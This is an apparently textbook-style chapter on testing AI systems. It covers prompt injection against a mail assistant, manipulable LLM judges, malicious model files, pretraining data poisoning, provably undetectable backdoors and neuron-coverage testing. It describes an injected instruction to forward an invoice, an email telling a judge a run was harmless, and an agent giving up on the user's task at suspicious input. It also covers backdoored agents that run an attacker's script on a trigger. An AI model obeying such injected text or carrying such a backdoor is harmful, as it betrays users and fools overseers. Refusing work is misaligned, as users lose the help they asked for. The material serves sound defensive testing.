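| $\Phi_{\text{adv}}$ | $\Phi_{\text{user}}$ | What the assistant did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | Accepted the invitation and ignored the hidden instruction |
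| 0 | 0 | Stopped when it found the hidden instruction, so Anna got no reply |
| 1 | 0 | Forwarded the invoice and forgot Anna |
| 1 | 1 | Did both, so the user may notice nothing wrong |

Only the first outcome is a full pass. The attack success rate, here the share of attacked runs in which $\Phi_{\text{adv}} = 1$, does not distinguish between the first two. He and colleagues warn that an agent trained with a single score for each run can learn to give up whenever outside data look suspicious, so they also report the share of attacked runs in which the agent finishes the user's task.

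A short script can evaluate both predicates in this example by searching the sent-mail folder for the invoice number, the attacker's address and a reply to Anna. It cannot be used to check whether the assistant properly completed the task "summarise my unread mail".

The attacker's predicate covers only the task that the tester chose. If the assistant puts the invoice in a web link instead of a mail, $\Phi_{\text{adv}}$ stays at 0 unless the script also checks links. It also stays at 0 if the assistant obeys the instruction but the mail server is down, even though the model has failed. Recording attempted tool calls as well as completed ones catches this failure. The company also cannot run the same script on live mail, because it will not know what the next attacker wants.

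### Rules at the system boundary

The tester can also leave the model's behaviour unspecified and state what the whole system must never do. "No mail leaves without approval" becomes

$$\text{if the system sends mail } m \text{ to } r \text{ at time } t, \text{ the user approved } (m, r) \text{ before } t.$$

This is a proper specification because it applies to every run, whatever the inbox contains, and a script can check it from a log of approvals and sent mail. The rule covers the pair $(m, r)$ because a rule that covered only the address would let an injected instruction change the text after the user approved it.

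Chen and Babar describe a similar approach in safety engineering, where researchers derived requirements for a pedestrian detector from requirements for the whole car. The detector needed its own requirements because the car has to brake in time. The mail rule requires less of the model, because conventional code can block an unapproved message.

The rule covers only outgoing mail. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot sent data out in a request for an image, so it would not have broken the rule. The rule also permits anything the user approves, including an email the user did not read carefully.

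### Judges that make mistakes

Even with these substitutes, some runs still need a person or a model to decide, for example, whether a summary is fair or whether a chatbot's answer gives real help to someone planning a crime. People are slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model, commonly called a judge.

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of real failures that it reports as failures, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of real passes that it reports as passes. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report a rate of

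$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta).$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for the share of correct answers, but it works equally well for the share of failures.

If a mail assistant fails in 1% of runs and a judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the expected counts in 10,000 runs are as follows:

| | Judge reports a failure | Judge reports a pass | Total |
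| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real pass | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The measured failure rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and 69% of the reported failures are false. The judge is still correct on 97.9% of the runs, but a judge that passed every run would be correct on 99%. Agreement with humans therefore means little without the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates and the share of cases that are real failures.

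If the tester knows the error rates, the formula can be turned around:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.0288 + 0.98 - 1}{0.98 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.01.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) observes that people who evaluate language models routinely leave it out, but warns against applying it indiscriminately.

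The warning matters most when failures are rare. Suppose people label 200 passing runs to measure the judge's specificity. The standard error is about one percentage point, so they could easily measure 97% or 99% instead of 98%. Using 97% gives a corrected failure rate below zero, while using 99% gives 2.1%. A weak judge makes the corrected rate less precise, because its variance grows with $1/(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2$, where the denominator is zero for a judge that guesses at random.

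For the mail assistant, a person could more simply review all 288 reported failures, which would remove the false ones if the reviewer is right about each. The 10 missed failures are harder to find because a random sample of 500 passed runs would probably contain none of them. Testers can estimate how many failures the judge misses by giving it runs they know are failures, though staged failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

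### How accurate judge models are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested how well judges tell harmful from harmless answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to help with something it would normally refuse. The study used 6,642 human-labelled answers from four openly available models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. One judge scored 45% on one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% on another's. Moving the threshold between harmful and harmless did not fix this.

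These errors changed which attack looked best. The Best-of-N attack tries random variations of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and normally counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. Even a judge with 98% specificity would flag at least one of 100 harmless answers about 87% of the time, if its errors were independent. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for false alarms.

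The coin-flip result probably exaggerates how bad judges are in ordinary use. To save effort, people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The judges and the models they judged are also old. The finding that the judges' accuracy varied with the attack and the model is more worrying, because the Rogan–Gladen correction works only if the judge has the same error rates in the test as in the labelled sample.

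Judges can do much better when the question is more factual. The judge in *SynChain* (2026) read logs of an AI agent's actions to decide whether an attack on the agent had succeeded. It agreed with people on 96 of 100 runs, and all four errors were false alarms. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, because a log can show whether a file left the machine, while the harmfulness of a paragraph is partly a matter of opinion. For the mail assistant, a judge should see the tool calls as well as the final reply, and a script should replace the judge wherever a predicate can decide whether the attack succeeded.

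A judge model is also a learned component and has the same kinds of flaws as the system under test. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that attackers could manipulate judges' verdicts, and that the judges' vulnerability depended heavily on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions. An injected email could contain one sentence instructing the assistant and another telling any later reader, including the judge, that the run was harmless. The tester should include such emails when measuring the judge's sensitivity.

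The accuracy of human judges needs to be measured too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' verdicts and agreed with 95%. That agreement is high enough for studying judges that are wrong nearly half the time. But if people wrongly marked 5% of passing runs as failures, a mail assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would appear to fail about 6% of the time.

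## Checking code, model files and training data before anything is run

Testers can find many of the mail assistant's flaws without sending it a message. For conventional code, the oldest method is review: a second programmer reads a change before it goes into use. Static analysis automates part of this work. A tool might report an injection flaw after tracing a search term from the search box to the database query. These tools raise false alarms and miss some flaws, but they examine code that a test run might never reach.

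Most programs consist largely of libraries that other people wrote. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists those libraries and their versions, so when someone publishes a CVE for an HTML library, the company can look up whether its renderer uses it. A digital signature shows who released a file. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file has not changed. A reproducible build lets outsiders check that the file came from the published source, because compiling that source should give them the same program, bit for bit. Without that check, a company could review harmless source code and then install a program built from different code.

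All of these checks work unchanged on the harness, the model-file loader and the server software that runs the models, which have the same flaws as other code. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Note VU#456290* (2026) describes one in Transformers, a library that loads models from Hugging Face, a website where people share them. The library is supposed to ask users before trusting code that comes with a model, but versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 downloaded a Python file from the model's repository and saved it to disk before asking. They did not run the file without consent, which limits the harm. A reviewer could have found the flaw by noticing that the two steps were in the wrong order. Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) reports three flaws in another Hugging Face library that were worse, because they let a malicious repository run code on any machine that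 loaded it.

### Model files that run code

Pickle files can run instructions as they load, but a model download can also take over a machine in other ways. On 24 November 2026, a Hugging Face account published a fake Llama model containing a credential stealer. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the model's configuration file directed the loader to Python files in the same repository. If the user had enabled the `trust_remote_code` setting, those files ran before the loader had read any weights. Five hours later the account published a second model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and the security company JFrog, which discovered them, found no real victims.

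GGUF, a common file format for running language models on one's own computer, packages the weights with a prompt template called the chat template. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program after the last block of weights. Someone who checked the chat template on the first day would have found nothing wrong with it, because the attacker only later changed it so that the model would print a command that unpacked the program.

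The "victims" in that title are 2,428 downloads, and some of the people who downloaded may never have run the command. Five models in three million is also a low rate, though the scan could detect only the kinds of malware it looked for. The company that builds the mail assistant should still record the hash of every file it approves, including the template, and repeat the checks whenever a file changes.

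### What file scanners miss

A scanner for Pickle files lists the operations in a file without running them and compares them with a list of forbidden ones. Such lists are incomplete. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a test file that uses `pathlib`, a standard Python library, to write wherever the attacker chooses. The scanner ModelScan passed it because `pathlib` was not on its list. ModelTracer, which loads the file and watches what happens, also passed it because it does not treat writing a file as malicious. ModelTracer caught another test file that ModelScan had missed, but only after the malicious call had run. Hugging Face's scanner combines lists of allowed and forbidden operations, and *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) finds the same weakness in it.

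A scanner can also read a file differently from the program that will load it. JFrog's *Unveiling 3 zero day vulnerabilities in PickleScan* explains that the PickleScan tool is only reliable if it interprets a file exactly as PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, would. A February 2026 advisory in OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database, describes a file in an older PyTorch format that PickleScan could not read. PickleScan printed an error and a summary listing no scanned files and no infected files. PyTorch then loaded the file and ran the command inside. A company whose script checked only the number of infected files would have approved it, so a file that the scanner cannot read should count as a failure.

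Model files are safer in a format that cannot contain instructions, such as safetensors, which stores only numbers and descriptions of them. PyTorch also has a setting that restricts what a Pickle file can do, and the OSV demonstration had to switch this setting off. Neither protects against malicious code in Python files elsewhere in the repository, so the tester has to check everything that comes with the weights.

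### What a signature on weights proves

Signatures would help users detect models that impersonate others. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported many fakes of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, on Hugging Face. One of the most popular contained no neural network and served only the attacker. Users who checked for the real maker's signature would have rejected it.

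A signature on a weights file proves only who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. A supplier that unknowingly trains on poisoned data will sign the poisoned model in good faith. A signature on a program has the same limit, but the buyer may also be able to review the program's source code.

Someone can review weights in this way when there are few of them. Suppose an attacker has given the word "quincunx" a weight of −12 in the small spam formula. A message with $z = 3$ has a spam probability of 0.95, and adding that one word lowers it to about 0.0001. A reviewer who sorted the weights by size would see the problem. In a large neural network, no single weight would stand out like this, because each weight contributes to many behaviours. People can run and study a model whose weights are public, but they cannot read it as they would read source code.

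### What interpretability can find

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into "features", which people can sometimes connect with a recognisable idea.

These methods work well when researchers already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Features separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so disabling one could leave the backdoor working. Disabling certain other features did suppress it.

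Looking for the expected sign of a backdoor can fail too. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model whose makers had planted a harmless trigger, nine tokens of Latin that made it continue in French. Simple classifiers trained to identify the language from the activations still output English through most of the later layers. The signal took a route that the model did not normally use for language.

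Other methods check for triggered inputs while the model is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that its method separates triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly, even for a model trained to evade this kind of detection. This could protect a running system, but it does not help a tester who has a new model and no triggered input. Interpretability methods can't currently show from a model's weights that it has no backdoor.

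### How much poison an attacker needs

Testers can't reliably find a backdoor in a model's weights, so it matters how easily someone could put one there. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. To test this assumption, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

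Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data, then gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured how unpredictable the continuations were. With 250 documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, whereas 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

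The team chose gibberish because a model can produce it straight after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They found the same pattern with a trigger that switched the language to German, and in fine-tuning, where they trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

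Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour. Their poisoned documents used ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a repair, to state that a trigger should lead to a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. After pretraining, they used only clean data to train the models into agents that type commands on a computer. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing such a path. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so for only 10.5% of requests.

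With 2,500 documents, the rare string triggered the backdoor on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. A backdoor that makes an agent act therefore seems to need far more than 250 documents, at least in models this small. However, the backdoor survived clean training, a question the 2025 study had left open.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments on public web pages:

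$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

An attacker's chance of getting a planted comment into the training data depends on the share of crawled pages with a comment section, the share of planted comments that survive text extraction, and the share of those that pass the training data filters. An attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents. Choosing only pages with comment sections would reduce that to about 6,300, if every site accepted the comment. The team inserted its comments into saved copies of pages, so moderators had no chance to delete them.

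It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that attacks worked better on larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that later training on clean data removed more of it from larger models. The results may differ because a preference behaves differently from a fixed command. Both teams used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

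### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

A dishonest company that trains the model itself has more control than a stranger who posts comments. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that such a trainer can sometimes hide a backdoor from every practical test. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The trainer keeps a secret key, which makes it possible to alter any input slightly and change the answer of $\tilde h$. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient algorithm $D$ that tries to tell the two apart,

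$$\left|\Pr[D(h) = 1] - \Pr[D(\tilde h) = 1]\right| \le \operatorname{negl}(n),$$

where $n$ sets the size of the key and $\operatorname{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$. The strength of this statement depends on what $D$ receives.

In the black-box version, $D$ can only send inputs and see the answers. The trainer can backdoor any classifier by adding a check that changes its answer when small details of the input contain a valid digital signature. Finding an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ would require forging a signature, so the proof depends on the existence of secure signature schemes. Someone with access to the weights might notice the added check.

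In the white-box version, $D$ receives all the weights and the training data. The proof then covers only particular kinds of network. One has a single hidden layer and computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The training program draws each $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random, then fits only the $w_i$ to the data. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret direction $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the answer. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers, not with the data or the training program. To anyone without $s$, the numbers look like ordinary random ones, provided that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard. It is hard if certain problems about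 lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, which cryptographers also assume when they design encryption to resist quantum computers. A similar proof for another single-layer network assumes instead that sparse principal component analysis is hard.

The theorem does not show that language models contain such backdoors, or that every backdoor is undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a trained model's weights do not follow. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the lattice version gives the trainer little advantage over someone without the key, who can find adversarial examples that are at least as strong. Their own construction works for deeper networks and gives the trainer a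 large advantage, but it requires a random, fixed first layer and later layers that meet strict conditions. They also cite an extension to language models that relies on a form of program scrambling too inefficient for practical use.

The theorem also does not cover attackers who can only poison data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a training program can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn it too. So the attacker cannot keep the rule secret the way a signing key stays secret. The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which are easier to get after an attack than before one.

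### Thompson's compiler

Conventional code can have a similar problem. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a backdoor in a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. When the compiler processed the login program, it added a secret password. When it processed its own source code, it added the backdoor code to the new compiler, including the code that made it copy itself. Thompson could then delete this code from the source, and every later compiler built this way would still contain it. Reviewing the source of the login program or the compiler would not reveal the backdoor.

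The dishonest trainer likewise leaves the data and the training program clean and tampers with something reviewers do not normally examine. But reviewers have more ways to check a compiler. An expert can read its machine instructions, though this is slow. Programmers can also build the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to build the source again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler bit for bit. This works if the unrelated compiler does not contain the same backdoor.

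The equivalent for a model is to repeat the training and compare the weights. This requires the same data, program and random numbers, and arithmetic that gives the same rounding errors each time. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the customer would also have to control the random numbers, for example by supplying them or having several independent servers generate them together. A company could repeat the training of its spam classifier, but repeating that of a large language model would be far too expensive for almost any customer. Repeating the training also would not expose poisoned data, because the model would learn the same backdoor from the same data.

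### The checks that remain

The mail company controls the training of its spam classifier, so it can record where the data came from, as NIST's AI development guidance (SP 800-218A) recommends. For each labelled message, it should store who marked it and when. It can then limit how many labels one account contributes and look for groups of accounts that mark the same spam as genuine. If it finds poisoned examples, it can use these records to decide which examples to leave out when it retrains.

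A company that gets its language model from a supplier mostly has to rely on that supplier when checking it. An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials (SBOM) to models and datasets, listing their versions and sources. If someone later reports that a dataset contained poisoned data, the company can check whether its model was trained on that dataset. The list is only as reliable as the supplier, and an accurate entry for a dataset does not mean that the dataset is clean.

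Suppliers can screen training data, but poisoned examples are rare and may look ordinary. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) had a language model rate training examples for signs of poisoning. When 12.5% of the examples were poisoned, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% were, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are tiny, but they suggest that at 0.00016% almost every flagged example would be a false alarm. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can teach a model a behaviour that never appears in the data, so searching the data for that behaviour would find nothing.

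The last kind of check requires running the model, preferably on an isolated machine. Ordinary quality tests don't detect poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models that Hu and colleagues built averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Guessing triggers is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{45}$ triggers nine tokens long.

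Specialised scanners do better. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research on one for models with public weights, which searches for a trigger without knowing what it is or what it does. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%, and a rate of 1% would flag about 33,000 of the repositories on Hugging Face. A company checking a single model can investigate a false alarm, but it can't treat a clean scan as proof that the model has no backdoor,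 especially if an attacker has tested the backdoor on the same scanner.

A scanner can also be useful without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt starts with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but a tester would know from them where to look.

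Testers should use realistic data to check for backdoors with naturally occurring triggers. A backdoor triggered by a company's name in a file path may never activate in tests with invented names, but could activate on the company's computers on the first day of use. The mail assistant's testers should therefore include the company's real name, addresses and folder names in their test inboxes, and block the test machine from sending anything out.

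## Generating tests and judging when there are enough

Testers need inputs to run the mail assistant on, and they have to decide when they have tried enough. For conventional code, they can use fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. They can judge their progress by coverage, a measure of how much of the program the inputs have exercised.

### The fuzzing loop

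A tester who wants to fuzz the mail parser starts with a few real emails and a fuzz target, a short program that passes each input to the parser. The fuzzer then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a saved email and change it at random, for example by flipping a bit, deleting a line or splicing in half of another email.
2. Run the parser on the result and record which parts of the code ran.
3. Save the new email if it reached code that no earlier email had reached, and otherwise discard it.
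4. Report the email if the parser crashed, hung or set off a memory checker.

The method works much better than random guessing because it saves the emails that reach new code. Suppose a flaw is in code that runs only when an attachment begins with four particular bytes. Four random bytes match about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the parser checks one byte at a time, the fuzzer saves the email that gets the first byte right and makes further changes to it. Once the fuzzer is changing the right position, each byte takes about 256 tries, so all four take about a thousand.

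Google's OSS-Fuzz service has run this loop continuously on open-source software since 2016. After five months it was processing 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities, in 47 projects (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that by July 2026 it had found tens of thousands of bugs, with almost no false alarms. Kilian and Ingram work for Google, but their claim about false alarms is plausible because each report comes with an input that anyone can run to see the failure. They say that AI agents that only read code, by contrast, often report flaws that are not real.

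A fuzzer reaches only the code that its fuzz targets lead to. In 2024, Google used language models to write more targets, which let fuzzers reach over 370,000 more lines of code in 272 projects, according to SC Media. The new targets exposed 26 vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* reports that one had been present for two decades in OpenSSL, a library that most secure websites rely on. In 2026, FuzzingBrain, an automated bug-finding project, reported another OpenSSL flaw, which was 25 years old and was found after someone repaired a broken fuzz target. Years of fuzzing are therefore weak evidence of security until the tester has checked which lines the fuzzer reached.

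### Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage

Suppose the permission check lets a person open a mailbox if they own it, or if the owner has shared it with them and they still work for the company. The code sets "allowed" to no, then changes it to yes if that rule holds.

| Test | Owns it | Shared with them | Still employed | Correct decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Allow |
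| 2 | No | No | Yes | Refuse |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Refuse |

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests ran, and test 1 alone gives 100%. Branch coverage also requires each decision to go both ways, which takes tests 1 and 2. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which engineers use for the most critical aircraft software, requires evidence that each condition can change the decision by itself. The four tests together provide this evidence, because tests 1 and 2 differ only in ownership, tests 2 and 3 only in sharing, and tests 3 and 4 only in employment. MC/DC usually takes about $n + 1$ tests for $n$ conditions, whereas trying every combination takes $2^n$.

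If the programmer forgot to look up employment status and always filled in "yes", former employees could keep reading shared mail, and only test 4 would catch the mistake.

Full coverage doesn't show that code is secure. If the page for downloading attachments has no permission check, a coverage tool won't reveal the omission, because it only marks existing lines that no test has run. Low coverage is more informative, since code that no test has run could contain any flaw. Each test also stands for many others. Any two people with the same three answers follow the same path through the check, so testing one is about as good as testing both.

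### One input runs every line of a network

That last property fails for a model. Here is a spam classifier with two neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ p - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ i + 10q - 0.5), \qquad z = h_1 - h_2$$

The inputs $p$, $i$ and $q$ count the words "prize", "invoice" and "quincunx" in a message, and the harness treats a message as spam if $z$ is above zero. An attacker has planted a backdoor by giving "quincunx" a weight of 10.

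| Message | $p$ | $i$ | $q$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $z$ | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Spam |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Spam |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9.5 | −7.5 | Genuine |
| D | 3 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 9.5 | −7.5 | Genuine |

The lecture slides *testing DNN* write a neuron as a program in which a loop adds up the weighted inputs and one "if" checks whether the sum is above zero. Message A runs every line of that program. It also takes both branches, because the sum is positive in one neuron and negative in the other. The "if" has only one condition, so A also achieves full MC/DC. Message C sets off the backdoor without running any new code. Changing the 10 to a 0 would remove the backdoor but leave the coverage report for message A unchanged.

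This also happens with real networks. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, and for every network those ten inputs executed all the lines of code.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons instead of lines. For a set of tests $T$, a set of neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$,

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

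The ten inputs that ran all the code activated between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, so neuron coverage can at least still increase after code coverage reaches 100%. In the two-neuron classifier with $t = 0$, message A gives 50% neuron coverage. Adding message B raises it to 100%, although the classifier still contains the backdoor.

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) refined the idea with a set of criteria called DeepGauge. One splits the range of values that each neuron took during training into $k$ sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Others count neurons that tests push outside that range, or neurons that rank among the $k$ most active in their layer. Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC to networks in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*.

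Counting sections would show that message B did not reach the upper range of $h_2$. But message D, with ten copies of "invoice", gives $h_2$ the same value as the trigger does, so a tester could cover every section without ever typing "quincunx".

*DeepXplore* was also a tool for finding errors. It altered inputs until networks trained for the same task gave different outputs, while trying to activate more neurons. It found thousands of these disagreements, including malware that some detectors classified as harmless. The ordinary test files for its PDF malware detectors had activated 100% of the neurons, but starting from 2,000 such files, the tool still found between 789 and 1,253 disagreements per detector, which a tester who stopped at full neuron coverage would have missed.

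### Does neuron coverage track faults?

The early evidence for neuron coverage was that adding adversarial examples to a test set tended to raise coverage. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) offered another explanation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, based on a preliminary study. They found adversarial examples almost everywhere in the finely divided space that structural coverage criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse. A search designed to produce adversarial examples will therefore find failures almost anywhere, and these are wrongly attributed to coverage. Consistent with this explanation, Aghababaeyan (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, cites studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs when all the inputs were natural.

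Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They varied the strength of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test sets, with over 200,000 images in total, for eight networks that read digits, recognise objects or steer cars. They then compared coverage with three qualities of a test set, using 64 results for each.

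| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the networks' answers are spread | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, but weaker evidence against using it as a measure, because an attack that must also activate more neurons is harder and might succeed less often for that reason alone. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call neuron coverage useless, and they point out that researchers have similar doubts about code coverage.

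Other studies also found little benefit from coverage measures. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) retrained networks on tests from a coverage-guided fuzzer. Coverage rose but the networks' quality did not, according to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed To Make Person Detection More Robust*, Pavlitskaya (2022) found several thousand failures in systems that detect people in images, but no evidence that the coverage measures helped make the systems more robust.

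In reply to the criticism of neuron coverage, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reached some positive conclusions, mainly that neuron coverage complements measures of how much an input differs from the training data. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accepted much of the criticism and designed a new criterion, NLC, based on how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together.

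NLC has its own problems, which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) describe in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with values +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing reduces "coverage". Yuan and colleagues avoided this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same test set changed the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

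For language models, the most direct evidence comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026). They altered 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly, making one set that left the model's answers unchanged and another that made them wrong. Across the criteria they tested, the increase in coverage differed by only 0.32% between the two sets, whereas the second set should have raised coverage much more if coverage tracked errors. In models of the type behind chat assistants, for example, coverage of values outside the training range rose by 0.216 with the harmless changes and by 0.221 with the harmful ones. Using coverage to guide the search produced slightly more adversarial examples, though the gain is reported as 4.56% in one part of the paper and 3.35% in another.

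Coverage did better at measuring variety. It correctly ranked varied test sets above sets made by lightly editing a few texts many times in 44 of 56 cases. A tester could use it to detect when thousands of generated attacks are nearly identical, though comparing the texts directly would take less computation.

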